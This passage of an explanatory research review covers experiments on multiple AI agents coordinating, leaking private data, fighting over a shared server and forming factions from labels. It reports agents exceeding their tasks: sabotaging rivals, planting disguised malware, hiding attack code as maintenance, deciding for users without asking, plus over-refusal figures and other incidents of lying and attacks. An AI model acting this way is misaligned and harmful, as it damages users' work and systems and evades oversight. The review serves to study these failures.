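| Team told the release manager's order | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, with the last fix dropped | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead told the order, with the last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse. Telling the agents to treat the fixes as one release gave them something close to a common goal, which helped Opus 5 but barely helped Sonnet 5. When the researchers also told the agents to judge each fix by what its user said would happen if it missed the release, Opus 5 reached 100%, but Sonnet 5 still gained little. Sonnet 5 did best with an explicit order of priority and a rule that the owner of the last fix must stand down. Without this rule, that owner's agent may start a test that can't finish in time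 and delay a more important fix. The researchers ran the version that ranked fixes by harm and the four with the release manager's order only four or five times each in this scenario, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

These results suggest that separate agents can work well together once a common ranking settles their disputes. The agents in the merge queue still worked for different developers but no longer had to argue about whose fix should go first.

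But someone has to set the ranking, or a rule for working it out, and the users have to accept it. The lead's instructions on the compute budget included the line "A zero allocation is a normal, defensible outcome", which is easier to accept from a manager than from a stranger's agent. The release manager had authority over all four developers, but people who share a booking site or a public road usually have no one with authority over them all. A ranking also helps little when one user's task undoes another's, as in Anthropic's turf war, because putting the tasks in order doesn't make them compatible.

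The simulated users were also unusually frank. Rosa volunteered that her job could wait, and Omar told his agent to drop as many jobs as it needed. If users know that the most urgent work goes first, they have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents that report their confidence to a coordinator. An agent can gain influence by overstating its confidence, even if the group's decision suffers. Coordinators are as vulnerable to exaggeration as teams with a ranking. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but only if the users are willing to pay.

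### Trusting one agent with everything

A coordinator does well partly because it sees every request, but this is also the main objection to using one. People may not want an agent that also serves their colleagues, customers or competitors to see all their requests.

Their reluctance would be reasonable. In the workplace tasks of Gupta and colleagues, a single shared agent mentioned 36.8% of the facts that didn't belong in the task. The rate fell to 26.4% for separate agents that communicated through a central one, and to 19.0% for separate agents that talked directly. Much of the drop came from the separate agents sharing less overall, including facts the task required. An agent scheduling a meeting, for example, needs to know that someone is busy at ten, but not that they have a medical appointment. Models rarely leaked details unrelated to the task, but they often leaked details that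 looked relevant or accompanied useful information.

Language models are also poorly prepared to serve several people. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training data normally has a single "user" whose instructions the model should follow, so requests from several people all appear under that one role. They tested 26 models on conflicting instructions, access to confidential records and scheduling. Even strong models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy, for instance, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

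Confidentiality also weakened over longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on helping people who were entitled to the information, because it refused too often. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so the two aims don't always conflict. These tests had clear rules about whose instructions took priority and who could see what, so they don't show how fairly a model would choose between users of equal standing.

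Software outside the model can enforce such rules. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system that checks permissions separately from the model's judgment. On the same benchmark, it protected private information in every access-control attack and made the four models tested more useful to authorised users. Such a system can stop Ana from reading Ben's records through a shared agent, but it can't ensure that the agent weighs their interests fairly, and both still have to trust whoever runs the system.

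The case for separate agents is stronger when users' interests are opposed. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a car seller who asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000 and wants to keep the lower figure private. An agent that also served the buyer would know both sides' limits, and each side would have to trust it not to use that knowledge to benefit the other.

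Giving each user their own agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will be loyal. Li and Shi tested 13 models as agents for one person dealing with another whose interests might differ. Nine models failed the person they represented in at most 19.5% of cases, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, and disclosed 124 email records.

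Agents that represent one person in a group can also reveal private information. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) placed such agents in simulated work chats and told them who should not receive sensitive information. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 26.7% of group chats, compared with 14.2% when answering a single person. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 23.5% and 9.9%.

A team that follows a common ranking may need less trust than a coordinator does. To rank overnight jobs, a lead has to know what each job costs and what happens if it doesn't run, but doesn't need access to the researchers' email. Agents still have to disclose some information, because they can't divide a burden fairly without knowing how heavy it is for each person. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents scheduled meetings while keeping their users' calendars private.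 The study found that when agents stay silent to protect privacy, the others can lack the information they need about how much schedule changes would disrupt each user to share the disruption fairly.

However, models that revealed less did not consistently have less fair outcomes. When some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed less than most models, and its share of the extra disruption was the furthest from its group's average. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less, but its share was the closest to the average.

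## Three copies of Claude given incompatible tasks

Ranking tasks by priority doesn't help when the tasks undo each other. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with such tasks, in which three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language.

The program was a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to migrate it to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. The agents had administrator rights, which let them shut down each other's programs and remove each other's access. At the start, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for up to four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

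The tasks created a conflict of interest, because the backend could end up in only one of the three languages, but the fight was avoidable. If the agents had noticed the problem early and asked which language to use, two users would still have been disappointed, but nobody would have lost hours of work to sabotage.

### From lost work to sabotage

If the Rust agent installs its new version and later finds something else running in its place, it has to guess what happened, because it doesn't know that two other agents have been given the same backend. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that others were impeding them on purpose. The other agents were in the way, but only because they were following their own instructions.

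The agents then tried to protect their work, which could easily make things worse. If the Rust agent sets up a program that restores its version whenever it disappears, the Go agent sees its own version vanish repeatedly and has more evidence of an attack.

The agents then began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. By this stage the agents did have hostile rivals, though none had been hostile at the start.

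Some agents also hid what they were doing. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version look like the TypeScript one, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent used a program to attack its rivals' work and gave the program a name that suggested routine system maintenance.

Misread intentions don't fully explain the conflict, because one Mythos Preview agent saw a case for locking its rivals out even after considering that they might be colleagues. It described revoking their access as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

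It also had no way of knowing whose instructions should take priority. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler warns that two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands the other's intent or authority. Learning that a rival has a legitimate task clarifies its intent, but the agents would still need to know which user was entitled to choose the language.

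### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome:

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going when the episode ended |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

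The 98% figure for Mythos 5 reflects only how episodes ended, not whether the agents were peaceful throughout. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these runs as truces, and says that Mythos-class models often locked out other agents before resolving a conflict productively.

Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may resort to force sooner. The results only partly support this. Newer models settled their conflicts more often and faster than the oldest ones, so capability may help agents end conflicts even if it doesn't prevent them. The models also differ in how Anthropic trained them, so the comparison can't show whether training or capability made the difference.

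The results also don't show what would happen in a group of different models. All three agents must agree to a truce, so a single refusal can prevent it. If each agent independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all three would agree only 73% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to make similar choices, which makes a truce more likely if that model tends to favor peace. A Mythos 5 agent facing two Opus 4.6 agents might reach a truce much less often than three Mythos 5 agents would.

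### Truces and a performance contest

Many truces began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They wrote apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. The Opus 4.8 agent with the disguised background program, or daemon, admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon".

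Anthropic suspects that these truces depend on whether a model considers what other agents want and how they will react. It blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to do this. This explanation fits the transcripts, but Anthropic did not test it, for example by prompting only some agents to consider their rivals' goals and comparing the two groups.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner keep the backend. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted their loss and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

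A contest can be better for every agent than continuing to fight, even if it isn't fair. Suppose each user values getting their own language at 1, each agent has a one in three chance of winning the fight, and fighting costs each user an amount *c*. Fighting is then worth 1/3 − *c* to each user, while a contest that their agent wins with probability *p* is worth *p*. The contest is better for that user if

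*p* > 1/3 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, an agent should prefer any contest that gives it more than a 13% chance of winning. One agent could therefore propose a contest that it expects to win almost 73% of the time, and the other two would still do better by accepting than by fighting.

The Rust agent did look for an advantage of this kind. It expected Rust to win a performance contest, whereas a random draw would have given all three languages the same chance. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or choosing a measure because it favours your side.

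Performance may also have little to do with what the users wanted. A user might prefer Go because their colleagues know how to maintain it, even if the Rust version is faster. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, users would at least report how much they valued each outcome. In the contest, the agent whose language did best on the chosen measure won, regardless of those values.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a related critique of the experiment, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' agreement dropped two of the three users' requirements. A better objection is that the agents chose which users would lose, using a measure no user had approved, when they could have stopped and asked. The loss itself is not a good argument against the contest, because at least two users had to be disappointed whatever happened.

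Anthropic's categories count a truce in which the agents call in a human the same as one in which they decide for themselves, although only the first leaves the choice with the users. A high truce rate therefore shows that the agents stopped fighting, but not that they served their principals well. Agents can also cooperate in harmful ways, such as fixing prices at their customers' expense.

The critique recommends rules that agents can't negotiate away. For example, the system could halt agents that keep overwriting each other's work and return the decision to a human, and someone independent of the agents could check whether the result is what the user asked for. The critique also points out that an orchestrator with real control could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began. Such an orchestrator would resemble the leads that helped agents divide a compute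 budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments. But choosing a language means telling two users that their projects won't happen, so the orchestrator would need authority from all three users.

### Goals, ignorance and access

In the experiment, the agents shared a model and its training, but they still came into conflict when given incompatible tasks, even though Anthropic hadn't assigned them rival personas or group labels. This result counts against the idea that copies of a model will cooperate because they are alike.

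It is harder to say how much of the fighting came from the incompatible tasks and how much from the agents' ignorance of each other. Separating these causes would take four conditions, and the published account reports only one of them:

| | Agents don't know about each other at first | Agents know about each other from the start |
|---|---|---|
| **Incompatible tasks** | Reported | Not reported |
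| **Compatible tasks** | Not reported | Not reported |

Telling agents with incompatible tasks about each other might prevent most of the damage if they then stopped and asked for help. If they fought anyway, designers would have to resolve the incompatible instructions first. Unexplained interference might be enough to make even agents with compatible tasks fight, for instance if each was migrating a different part of the backend and their changes accidentally broke each other's work.

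Agents can settle competing claims easily when they belong to one team. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents running on seven models had to divide goals between them and had 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over those goals. Agents on five of the models agreed on how to resolve more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round. On average, every model's teams finished sooner than when a fixed rule based on the agents' numbers settled each conflict. But agents in this experiment helped their own team by giving way, whereas in the turf war they would have failed their users. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't substitute for testing the missing conditions.

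The agents' administrator rights are another possible cause. Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have clashing goals and enough power to pursue them. That is too strong as a general rule, because how often agents in this position sabotage each other also depends on the model. Opus 5 agents that shared a compute budget could have cancelled other users' jobs without consent, but never did.

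Several outside commentators recommend giving agents only the permissions they need. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) also advises administrators to isolate agents from core systems and check their logs regularly. Without administrator rights, the agents might not have been able to lock each other out. But if all three could still install a new backend, they could have kept replacing each other's versions. Restricting permissions limits the damage a conflict can do, but two of the users still have to give way.

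The critique also warns against using the results to estimate how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't describe the case. The researchers deliberately combined contradictory tasks with administrator rights, which is probably rare in normal use, according to the critique. The experiment is a stress test of how a conflict develops once it has begun.

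The aggression may not be specific to meeting other agents. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic identified a recurring problem it calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In one incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. The same model reached a truce in 98% of the turf-war episodes, so making peace with copies of itself doesn't show that it is careful in general. A useful test would be to have an ordinary software fault repeatedly undo a single agent's work. If the agent still resorted to extreme measures, the presence of rivals would explain less of the turf war.

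### Persistence and giving way

Making agents less persistent could create a different problem. Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers have to avoid two opposite failures. Agents that pursue their own goals too eagerly may turn small mistakes into serious conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative, while agents that defer too readily to a group may abandon their assigned tasks and join in something harmful. Anderson cites OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, one of which reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

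Both tendencies appear in the turf war. The agents that kept escalating were too attached to their tasks, while the Go and TypeScript agents gave up theirs after losing a contest their users knew nothing about. Anderson thinks it is important to know how readily agents will drop their own task for one assigned by a group, because strong deference to the group makes large-scale collusion more likely.

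Training can make agents more deferential or more combative. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to their deference in the Hugging Face attack. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. When it left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared from the business simulation, but Opus 4.8 agents still sabotaged each other in the turf war.

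## Visible labels that split a cooperative group

The agents in the turf war had incompatible tasks, but people can take sides with much less reason. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people into groups on trivial grounds, such as which abstract painters they preferred, and the participants still favoured their own group. As Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) explain in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, this bias did not require a shared history, a shared ideology or any contact between the members. Psychologists call these "minimal groups", because the members have only a label in common. In a typical test, each person divides points or money between a member of their own group and a member of the other.

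Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up the same habit. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are" and found biases similar to people's. Completing a sentence is very different from working in a team, but *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests more directly whether labels can split agents that share a goal.

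### Two games that everyone wins or loses together

The researchers formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, all open-weight models that anyone can download and run. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two peers of its choice.

In the first game, Leader Election, the group succeeded if one agent got at least three quarters of the votes. In the second, Exclusion, the agents voted on which peer to remove. Each removal required about two thirds of the votes, and the group succeeded once few enough agents were left. Groups had 20 rounds, or 30 for Exclusion with 25 agents. No agent scored points for becoming leader, surviving or helping its own family.

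The researchers varied what the agents knew about each other:

- **No labels.** Agents saw only individual names, such as "agent_3".
- **True labels.** Agents also saw their own model family and everyone else's.
- **Shuffled labels.** Every agent had a false family name, which it and its peers saw.
- **Colours.** A colour such as teal or coral replaced each family name, in both the true and the shuffled arrangement.

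### How to detect a faction

Whenever one agent sent its vote to another, the researchers checked whether the recipient cast the same vote in the next round, then compared pairs that shared a label with pairs that didn't. In groups of nine with equal families and true labels, the average rate of agreement was 2.5 times as high within families as between them in Leader Election, and 4.7 times as high in Exclusion. Pairs that never made contact counted as zero, so these ratios reflect both whom agents wrote to and whom they followed.

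Agents can prefer their own family a little without the group splitting up. The researchers therefore also used an algorithm that, without seeing the labels, clustered agents that often adopted each other's votes. They then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. A set of 50 runs counted as factional only if both the preference and the match passed statistical tests.

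All 24 sets with true or shuffled family names met this standard, and none of the 12 sets without labels did. The table shows the range of matching scores across group sizes and compositions.

| What agents saw | What the researchers compared the clusters with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
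| Shuffled family names | Names the agents saw | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours the agents saw | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Shuffling the names separates the effect of the label from the effect of the model behind it. If agents had grouped together because they ran on the same model, the clusters would have matched the true families, but they matched the announced names much better. The match with the true families passed the tests only in groups of nine with families of four, three and two. In those groups, giving every agent a false name forces all members of one family to share the same false name, so the announced names partly reproduce the true families.

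Agents still split into factions in every set when the labels were shuffled colours, so the reputations of companies or models can't explain the split. Shuffled colours carry no reputation and don't correspond to any model family, which makes them the closest equivalent to Tajfel's groups.

The underlying model may matter a little. In Leader Election, true names produced higher matching scores than shuffled ones at every group size. Perhaps a label has more effect when the agents that share it also think alike, or perhaps some agents doubted a false name. When the researchers gave models a false family name and asked which family they belonged to, 78% of answers repeated the false name and 11% gave the true one.

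Agents in the groups without labels still had distinct names, such as "Agent_3", whereas several agents can share a label such as "Qwen" or "teal". The experiment is therefore evidence against shared group labels, but not against individual names or private numbers like those in the server experiment.

### The cost of splitting

Groups with true labels took 30% more rounds on average than groups without labels and generated 55% more tokens. Their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for groups without labels. The averages for rounds and success exclude Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible under any condition.

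| Success rate | No labels | True names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 agents | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader Election, 12 agents | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election, 25 agents | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion, 9 agents | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion, 12 agents | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Exclusion, 25 agents | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions, 9 agents | 82% | 75% | 72% |
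| Science questions, 12 agents | 72% | 64% | 62% |

In Leader Election, the factions usually delayed agreement without preventing it. Groups of nine took 9.8 rounds with true labels and 6.9 without. Performance fell more in Exclusion because a group has to agree again for every removal, and groups of 12 were already close to the time limit without labels.

The last two rows come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Each agent stated its own answer while the group elected a leader, and the leader's answer when elected became the group's. Labels again produced factions, and groups got fewer questions right.

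In one run, a Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one. The first agent wrote only to two other Qwen agents, received the same wrong answer from both and adopted it. The group then elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and got the question wrong. But a group also failed if it elected nobody, so some of the lost accuracy may come from slow elections rather than worse reasoning. Taking a majority vote on the answers instead would show how much the labels affect what agents believe.

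### Loyalty or a convenient way to agree

The agents may have used the labels for convenience rather than out of anything like loyalty. In Leader Election, they had to settle on one of many candidates with no obvious difference between them. Game theorists call an option that stands out in such a situation a focal point. Voting for someone with the same label is an easy way to reduce the number of options, and an agent can do it without caring who wins.

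The harm labels did was not significantly different between groups with unequal families and groups with equal ones. Labels should have helped the unequal groups if agents had used them well. With families of four, three and two, for example, everyone could have agreed to pick a leader from the largest family. Instead, each family seems to have been its own focal point, which gave the group several rival candidates.

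The agents' messages suggest a mixture of motives. One Qwen agent, told it was a GPT model, wrote to another supposed GPT agent that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Another agent treated the label as evidence of quality, backing a Qwen peer on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". Between 59% and 62% of Leader Election messages named a family when labels were true, and none did when there were no labels. The reasons a model gives may not be the real cause of its vote, but the agents clearly paid attention to the labels.

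The games also encourage factions more than the researchers' term "no-stakes" implies. Exclusion ended when the number of survivors matched the size of the smallest family. With four families of three, for example, it ended with three agents left, so one family could survive intact. Any game about whom to remove also invites coalitions. In Leader Election, the instructions gave the leader the job of speaking to humans for the group and relaying their orders, so an agent could reasonably think it mattered who won. In a better test, agents would have to agree on something unconnected to any group, such as a meeting time.

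### Labels when generosity has a price

The faction experiments did not include models whose weights are not public, such as the Claude models and most OpenAI models. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, but in a different game. Eight agents were split arbitrarily into two groups and shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and one from the other group.

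Most earlier experiments of this kind had not let agents keep any points, so they gave up nothing by favouring their own group. When the researcher let agents keep points, the median effect of the label alone fell from about 6 points to about 2 among the twelve OpenAI models that had shown a large effect.

Agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do. A further test replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows how many more points agents gave to their own group than to the other. The two "label only" columns show how much the label added to that difference for agents with no history. The other columns come from the version in which agents could keep points.

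| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | After groups favoured themselves | After equal splits | After own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
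| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The last column is hard to explain by loyalty, since an agent attached to its group should not copy members who favour outsiders. The researcher concludes that agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed, and that they used the labels to decide which strangers to treat that way.

An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh the label. In another invented history, groups favoured their own members, but one member of the agent's group had always been stingy to it and one outsider had always been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. The sizes of these effects depend somewhat on how the task is worded, and for some smaller models a plainer wording removed the effect of history.

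This may explain how factions grow in the voting games. A slight initial preference for the same label would show in the votes agents receive, and later agents could copy it. The faction study did not test this, for instance by comparing early rounds with late ones.

It also suggests that groups of GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 might not split over labels, since these models showed almost no bias when they had only a label. However, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 readily copied favouritism once they had seen it, so they might start taking sides if they worked alongside smaller models that did.

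### Whose mistakes agents accept

Labels can also affect which claims agents believe. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models a question together with the same wrong answer from seven peers, and measured how often the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer. They switched in 13.3% of cases when there were no group labels, 16.4% when the peers belonged to the model's own colour group, and 4.2% when the peers belonged to the other group. The corresponding figures in a 1990 experiment on people were 32%, 58% and 8%.

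The fall to 4.2% counts as an improvement only because the majority was always wrong. An agent that dismisses the other group will also dismiss its good advice. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had personas that resembled each other to different degrees. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from peers with dissimilar personas and accepted wrong answers more often from similar ones. The bias increased steadily with the difference between the two peers' similarity to the agent.

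When Soffer and colleagues added one peer from the other group who gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, in 21.4% of cases compared with 16.7% without the dissenter. These figures average over groups divided by colour, by model family, and into AI and humans. In the human experiments that inspired the test, a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity.

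Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. The agents in the voting games also reasoned, sometimes at great length, but still formed factions. Reasoning may help more when a question has an answer to work out than when a group only has to choose someone. But it did not prevent factions on the science questions, where agents had to work out an answer and choose someone.

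Humans seem to be a partial exception to agents' bias against outsiders. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) placed 64 agents in two groups and had them choose from 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. Agents favoured their own group when both groups were agents, but the bias disappeared when they were told the other group was entirely human. It could return if agents were unsure whether they were dealing with a human.

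Soffer and colleagues similarly found that a wrong majority labelled as human had about as much influence on models (11.8%) as an unlabelled one, while a wrong majority labelled as AI assistants had more (17.4%). So agents may give extra weight to other AI systems without penalising humans as outsiders.

### Keeping labels from the agents

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes hiding group labels from the agents as a remedy. The orchestrator, the software that runs the agents, still records which company's model wrote each message, so it can assign work to suitable models and trace faults. The agents see only what they need for the task, such as descriptions of each other's capabilities.

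Even without labels, models might recognise their own family by its writing style. To test this, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probabilities to messages from their own family, whether or not they saw labels. Groups without labels did not split by family, so this similarity was not enough to cause factions.

The capability descriptions are a weaker part of the proposal because the researchers did not test them. If four agents are described as "good at coding" and four as "good at research", each description is also a shared label. Soffer and colleagues saw this problem when they labelled peers as safety-aligned or not. Models trusted the safety-aligned peers more, but still favoured peers that shared their own status. Describing each agent individually might avoid creating groups, but it would make prompts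 longer.

Hiding labels also requires someone who controls what all the agents see. A company can do this for its own system, but agents from different companies that meet in a market can introduce themselves however they like. Instructions may help there. Lei and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt to reduce the effect of similar personas on GPT-4o, and the most effective told the agent to judge arguments only on their logic. Removing the persona descriptions brought the bias close to zero.

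### Debate without names

Some designers go further and hide who wrote each answer. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Each agent's prompt usually labels that agent's earlier answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed this label, so the agent saw two unattributed answers.

They measured how often an agent that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer, minus how often it kept its own. In their model of debate, this gap has two parts:

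gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief

The first part reflects the agent's opinion of the answers, and the second reflects only whose they are. If the agents are copies of one model, the first part should average out to zero, because either copy could have written either answer. Any average gap that remains comes from the attribution.

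When answers were attributed, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 0.61. Without attribution, the figures were 51% and 49%, a gap of 0.02. Attribution made agents defer to their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Anonymity did not always remove the gap. For Llama-8B on the same questions, the gap went from 0.15 to −0.16, so the agents now favored their own answers about as much as they had favored their peers' answers.

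Agents that defer less are also less likely to correct their own mistakes when a peer is right. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one fell by 64%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer fell by 15%. The net effect is good if both kinds of disagreement are about equally common, but agents with much better-informed peers could become less accurate. Agents also can't learn whose answers tend to be reliable if authorship is hidden, though they still can if only the model family is hidden.

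### Camps without labels

A group may still split after its labels are removed. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 100 simple learning agents that exchanged opinions on yes-or-no questions. Agents came to trust those they agreed with. They learned from speakers they trusted and moved away from the opinions of speakers they distrusted. These rules alone could divide a population into two hostile camps.

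The researchers then gave each agent one of two arbitrary labels and made some agents biased. If *h* is how strongly a listener agrees with a message, a biased listener acts as if its agreement were

*h* + *b* when the speaker shares its label, and *h* − *b* when the speaker doesn't

The camps were either unrelated to the labels or matched them in both trust and opinion, depending on the size of *b* and the share of biased agents. When the bias was very strong, trust followed the labels regardless of the agents' opinions. Testing one agent alone could reveal its bias but not which of these outcomes the population would reach. The bias was built into the simulation, so the results show what a bias could lead to but don't measure how biased real agents are. In separate tests, a language model's opinion changed in the direction the rules predicted in 95% of cases, and its trust did so in 86%.

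Agents in the voting games could also have formed camps without labels. The researchers compared clusters in the groups without labels only with the true model families, so a low score does not rule out clusters formed on some other basis. Any such clusters did less harm, since the groups without labels agreed faster and succeeded more often. An operator that hides labels can use the same records of votes and messages to check whether its agents are splitting up anyway.

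## Agents that know they face a copy of themselves

If group labels can split agents into factions, telling agents that they are all the same might keep them united. An agent that believes it is facing a copy of itself can predict the copy's behavior by examining its own reasoning. This might let the two cooperate even where standard game theory predicts that they won't.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this idea with the public goods game, which economists use to measure cooperation. In the two-player version, each player gets 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes *C* when the pool holds *T* therefore ends the round with

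10 − *C* + 0.8*T*

Each contributed point returns 0.8 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. The contributor loses 0.2, but the pair gains 0.6. If each player contributes everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 contributes 10 | Player 2 contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes 10** | 16, 16 | 8, 18 |
| **Player 1 contributes 0** | 18, 8 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one with the flooded job queue. Each player always does better by contributing nothing, so in the only Nash equilibrium each gets 10, although both could have had 16.

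### Superrationality and the causal reply

Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* and related columns, argued that truly rational players would cooperate. Both players face the same payoffs and reason equally well, so they will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then 16 each or 10 each, and a player who sees this will contribute. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrational. It requires the players to be in the same position, to reason alike and to know this about each other.

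The argument doesn't claim that one player's choice influences the other's. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, an essay on the website LessWrong, quotes Hofstadter denying that the argument involves "any mystical kind of causality".

Critics reply that you can't affect your copy's decision. Whatever it does, you get 2 more points by keeping yours than by contributing: 18 rather than 16 if the copy contributes, and 10 rather than 8 if it doesn't. People who accept causal decision theory judge an action only by what it causes, so they keep their points. Under evidential decision theory, you instead judge an action by what you should expect to happen given that you have chosen it. If you contribute, you should expect that your copy has too.

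Both sides can agree that two copies will probably act alike, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to contribute. Two copies that both accept the causal argument will also act alike, by both keeping their points, so being copies doesn't ensure that they choose the better option.

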